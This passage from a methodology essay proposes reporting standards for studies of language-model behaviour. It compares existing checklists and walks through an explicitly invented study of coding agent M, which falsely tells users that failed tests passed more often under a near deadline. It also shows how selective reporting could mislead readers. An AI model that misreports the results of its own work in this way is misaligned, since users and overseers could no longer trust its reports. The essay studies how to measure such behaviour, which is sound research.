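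| Disclosure of runs | Number of runs and prompts tried | Every batch, including dropped ones | Every comparison tried | Every model tried | The best of 50 results means less than the only one |
| Independent replication | None | Optional | A fresh sample by a second team, before anyone relies on the result | New prompts and another model, by a second team | A team can repeat its own mistake |

Fifty prompts is a rough minimum. If the true difference between two conditions varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error is nearly 3 points with 50 prompts and more than 4 with 20, even with unlimited runs per prompt.

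A claim that a model never does something belongs in the rate column, and the team should report the upper bound on the rate.

### What existing checklists cover

The best-known checklist for this kind of research is GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) published in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They started with 29 candidate items, had 80 experts vote on a revised list, and kept the 14 items that more than two-thirds of the experts supported. Researchers who fill it in report the exact model version, date of access, temperature, seed, number of runs and prompts. They also describe any human checks of the outputs and say whether they have shared their code.

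The full wording of *GUIDE-LLM* nearly covers abandoned prompts. Researchers who refined their prompts should describe how much they changed them and whether they did so after seeing outputs, but they don't have to give a number. A team that tried 20 prompts and kept the only one with a significant result could honestly write "we refined the wording over several rounds". The checklist also has no item for error bars, the reason for the sample size, or preregistration. Transcripts and comparisons with other models are optional because they didn't get enough votes.

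The main guidance for software engineering, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), covers more of the statistics and separates what researchers must do from what they should do. Researchers must report the model version, settings, date and prompts. They should repeat their experiments, justify the number of repetitions, use statistical tests to compare models, and explain how they chose between versions of a prompt. The guidelines suggest a changelog for prompts but don't require a count of rejected versions or a plan made in advance.

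They also cite an earlier review as evidence that researchers often neglect basic requirements. Of the 85 software engineering papers on language models that it examined, 18 used OpenAI's models and supplied their materials. Only five of those 18 papers had materials complete enough to run, and none of the results could be fully reproduced.

Conferences already ask about failed work, but mostly in terms of computing. In its 2026 checklist, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors to disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for example on failed attempts. It also asks whether they report error bars and what variation these capture. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to computational linguistics conferences, goes further and asks authors to report the results of their hyperparameter searches (for settings such as the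 learning rate), including searches that they stopped early or that didn't produce the best result. It also asks them to say whether a figure is a single run, an average or a maximum.

A prompt isn't usually called a hyperparameter, so authors could follow that rule and still leave out their rejected prompts. Reporting the total computing used doesn't help either, since 10,000 runs could be one large comparison or 50 small ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI companies' reports on chemical and biological risks, has the closest existing rule. It asks companies that make extra runs under substantially different conditions to report the result of each variation.

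The two conference checklists, GUIDE-LLM and the software engineering guidelines all lack an item for preregistration, and none of them sets different requirements for different types of claim. Conferences could fill the largest gap by asking researchers how many prompts they tried and what happened with the ones they did not report. Vaccaro, one of GUIDE-LLM's many co-authors, wants reviewers to ask how many configurations a team tested.

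### A study of deadlines, from pilot to result

The following study and its numbers are invented. A team wants to know whether a coding agent, M, misreports a failed task more often when told that a deadline is near. The team deletes a file that the tests need, so the tests can't pass, then asks M to fix a bug, run the tests and report back. A report counts as false if it claims that the tests passed.

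The control request includes the sentence "The release goes out in three weeks." Without it, the control would differ from the deadline condition in two ways, because only the deadline request would mention a release.

In the pilot, the team tests six sentences about a near deadline on ten tasks, running each task ten times with each sentence. The control gives 9 false reports in 100 runs, and the six sentences give 10, 12, 13, 16, 17 and 21. The highest count comes from "The release goes out in 20 minutes and everyone is counting on you", which adds social pressure to the deadline. The team chooses the plainer "The release goes out in 20 minutes", with 16 false reports, because it differs from the control only in the time.

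Two people check one of the false reports against the log and agree that it is false. The team can now write, "M told a user that tests had passed when they had failed." The team can also describe the six comparisons if it labels them exploratory and gives all six counts.

Next, the team decides that a difference of five points would matter to users, and calculates how many tasks it needs. In the pilot, the true difference seemed to vary between tasks with a standard deviation of about 10 points, a variance of 0.01. The variance between repeated runs of the same task was about 0.08 in the control condition and 0.12 with a near deadline. With K runs per task in each condition, Miller's planning formula gives

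tasks needed = 7.85 × [0.01 + (0.08 + 0.12)/K] / 0.05²

| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 1,320 |
| 10 | 95 | 1,900 |
| 50 | 44 | 4,400 |

Preparing a task takes someone half an hour and a run costs 20 cents, so the team chooses ten runs and rounds up to 100 tasks. It draws 100 open-source projects at random from a public list and takes one bug from each, so that no two tasks share code.

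The registered plan contains the pilot counts, the scoring rule, the seeds and the exact requests. It also states what the team will conclude. If the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero, M misreports more often with a near deadline. If the interval lies entirely below five points, any increase is too small to matter. If neither is true, the study is inconclusive. (If both are true, there is an increase, but a small one.)

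The team makes three sets of 1,000 runs in shuffled order, one with the near deadline and two with the distant one. Comparing the two distant-deadline sets serves as the null test. A judge model then scores all 3,000 reports. It receives the log and the report but not the request, and a script blanks out any mention of time, since a phrase like "ready for your release in 20 minutes" would reveal the condition.

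The judge flags 371 reports. Two people who don't know the conditions read all of them and reject 13, which leaves 358. They also read 300 of the unflagged reports, chosen at random, and find two that are false. At that rate the judge missed about 18 in total, or 0.6 points per set. The misses would hardly affect the difference if they were spread evenly between the conditions, but two cases are too few to check whether they were. The readers also guess the condition of 100 reports, half from each, and get 52 right, so the blinding seems to have worked.

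The team then unseals the conditions. The two distant-deadline sets contain 97 and 103 false reports, a difference of 0.6 percentage points with an interval from −1.9 to 3.1. The team may write that identical prompts gave similar rates. The similarity makes a gross fault unlikely, but the team can't check whether its intervals are the right width from one null comparison, as Kaplan could from 40.

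The near-deadline set contains 158 false reports. Under the plan, the first distant-deadline set is the control, so the difference is 15.8% − 9.7% = 6.1 points. The team then calculates the difference for each of the 100 tasks. These differences have a standard deviation of 17 points, so the standard error of their average is 17/√100 = 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 9.4 points.

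The team may now write, "On 100 bug-fixing tasks that could not succeed, M reported success in 15.8% of runs when told that the release was 20 minutes away and in 9.7% when told that it was three weeks away (difference 6.1 points, 95% interval 2.8 to 9.4)." It shouldn't yet make claims about deadlines in general, because it tested only one sentence. It also shouldn't write that M lies, because it hasn't shown that M represented the tests as failed while reporting that they passed.

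### A second team tries new prompts and another model

A second team registers three further comparisons and recruits its own scorers. It first repeats the original prompts on M. It then prepares 200 new bugs and has people who haven't seen the first study write 20 new pairs of sentences about near and distant deadlines. Finally, it gives the new prompts to N, another company's model.

| Model and prompts | False reports, distant deadline | False reports, near deadline | Difference (95% interval) |
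|---|---|---|---|
| M, original prompts | 10.4% | 15.2% | 4.8 points (1.5 to 8.1) |
| M, new prompts | 8.9% | 12.4% | 3.5 points (1.0 to 6.0) |
| N, new prompts | 3.1% | 3.4% | 0.3 points (−0.9 to 1.5) |

The first row replicates the original comparison. The second row supports the broader claim that M misreports failed bug fixes more often when told that a deadline is near. The best estimate for deadlines in general is 3.5 points, because the original 6.1 came from a single sentence about a deadline.

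The result for N rules out an increase as large as M's 3.5 points, so nobody can claim that coding agents in general respond to deadlines this way. But the team can't conclude that N is less sensitive to deadlines than M. M's rate rose by about two-fifths, from 8.9% to 12.4%. If N's rate of 3.1% also rose by two-fifths, the increase would be 1.2 points, which is inside N's interval. The conclusion depends on whether the team compares percentage points or ratios, so it should have chosen one in its plan.

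### How to mislead with the same data

A team that wanted a striking headline could have stopped after the pilot and published only the result for the sentence that produced the most false reports. The team would have reported that deadline pressure more than doubles dishonesty, from 9% to 21% (p = .02). The numbers are accurate, but readers wouldn't know that five other sentences were tested, or that this one also included a statement that everyone was counting on M.

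The main study also leaves room for selective reporting. Suppose that on one of the 100 tasks M made no false reports in ten runs with the distant deadline and five in ten with the near one. That difference gives p = .03, and a paper about that task alone could include five alarming transcripts. A paper could also report the overall result as "63% more false reports" without saying that M was honest in 84% of the near-deadline runs.

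M's developer could use the data to suggest the opposite. If it analysed only 20 of the tasks and found the same average difference, the interval would run from about −1 to 14 points, and the developer could announce "no significant effect of deadlines". It could also cite the result for N as a failed replication, although N is a different model.

The standard wouldn't prevent anyone from writing these sentences. But if the paper had included all six pilot sentences and all 100 tasks, a reader could have seen within minutes what was wrong.

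### Speed and cost

Safety researchers could reasonably object to requiring the full standard for every claim, because a model could harm people while they are still completing the required documentation. Under standards matched to the type of claim, the team in the example could have published M's first false report on the day they found it, with the log, the settings and the number of runs. A developer could also have told its users to check M's test results before knowing whether deadlines matter.

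The comparison takes longer, mainly because of the human work. If each run lasts ten minutes and 50 run at once, 3,000 runs take ten hours. Preparing 100 tasks takes 50 hours, and reading 671 reports at three minutes each takes each reader about 34 hours. A small team could finish in two or three weeks. Another drawback, which Vaccaro concedes, is that a team may have to report a planned analysis that it later recognises as a poor choice. The team can report a better analysis alongside it, labelled as unplanned.

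The cost of the runs depends on the task. At 20 cents each, the 3,000 runs cost $600, which many university groups could afford. If each run were a long software project costing $10, they would cost $30,000. NeurIPS accepts the expense of computing as a reason to leave out error bars, but a laboratory with less money would do better to make a more modest claim. To detect a difference of ten points instead of five, the team would need only 24 tasks and 480 runs for the main comparison. It could also reuse tasks that another group has published, which would save most of the preparation.

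Richer laboratories have an advantage with general claims, which need more prompts, more models and a second team. Lowering the standard for everyone else wouldn't remove this advantage, because their results would be less reliable. Sharing the work would help more, with one group writing the tasks and another running them. The standard also shouldn't penalise outsiders for what a company withholds. If a service doesn't let users set a seed or temperature, a team can meet those requirements by reporting this and saving every output.

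### Box-ticking

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Someone who invented their results could fill in any such checklist as easily as an honest author. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an AI assistant that helped authors verify their checklist answers, but it compared those answers only with the text of the paper. It could therefore confirm that a paper claimed to report error bars, but not that anyone had calculated them correctly.

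Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that people can game any checklist. They reply that authors often leave out essential details, such as the exact model version, through oversight, and that a short list of reminders helps with this. Such a list does guard well against careless omissions, but it does not prevent dishonest reporting.

One conference has tried checking the answers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors state how to reproduce each table and figure, and an AI agent tests their code. In one example, the script ran without errors but its output didn't match the paper. When the agent finds a problem, it drafts a query for the authors. If the query is approved, the paper goes through a second check after the authors respond. The audit can expose false answers about the submitted code, but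 not prompts the authors tried and never submitted.

Checklists are also harder to fill in thoughtlessly if the answers are numbers or files. An author can tick "yes" beside "Did you report your prompt development?" without checking, but has to count to answer "How many prompts did you try?" A false count is also a specific lie that a co-author could expose or a log could disprove.

Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher, would prefer fewer rules. In *Standard error of what now* (2025), he complains of "statistics creep" at NeurIPS, where a question about error bars has grown into a set of rules. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), he supports only one mandate, for openness about code, data and models, and quotes Andrew Gelman as valuing preregistration but not wanting to require it. The proposed standard is compatible with Gelman's position if journals use it to decide what authors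 may conclude instead of which papers to publish. A team with no plan could still publish its comparison, but would have to call it exploratory.

### When less evidence is enough

Exploratory work needs only to be labelled as exploratory and to include an honest count of what the team tried. A developer who tests a new version every night can also skip the plan and the second team, because a false alarm wastes an hour and the next night's runs will probably reveal the mistake.

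Very large effects need fewer runs. For an effect as large as the one in Vaid's study of cheating, ten runs of each condition will almost always show the difference. The team still needs several prompts and a matched control, since a single leading sentence can produce a large effect as easily as a small one.

Reassuring findings should meet the full standard even when they are urgent. Suppose a developer wants to let M deploy code without human review because a test on 20 tasks found no increase in false reports near deadlines. The test would probably have missed an increase of five percentage points, which users would then discover when the software failed.
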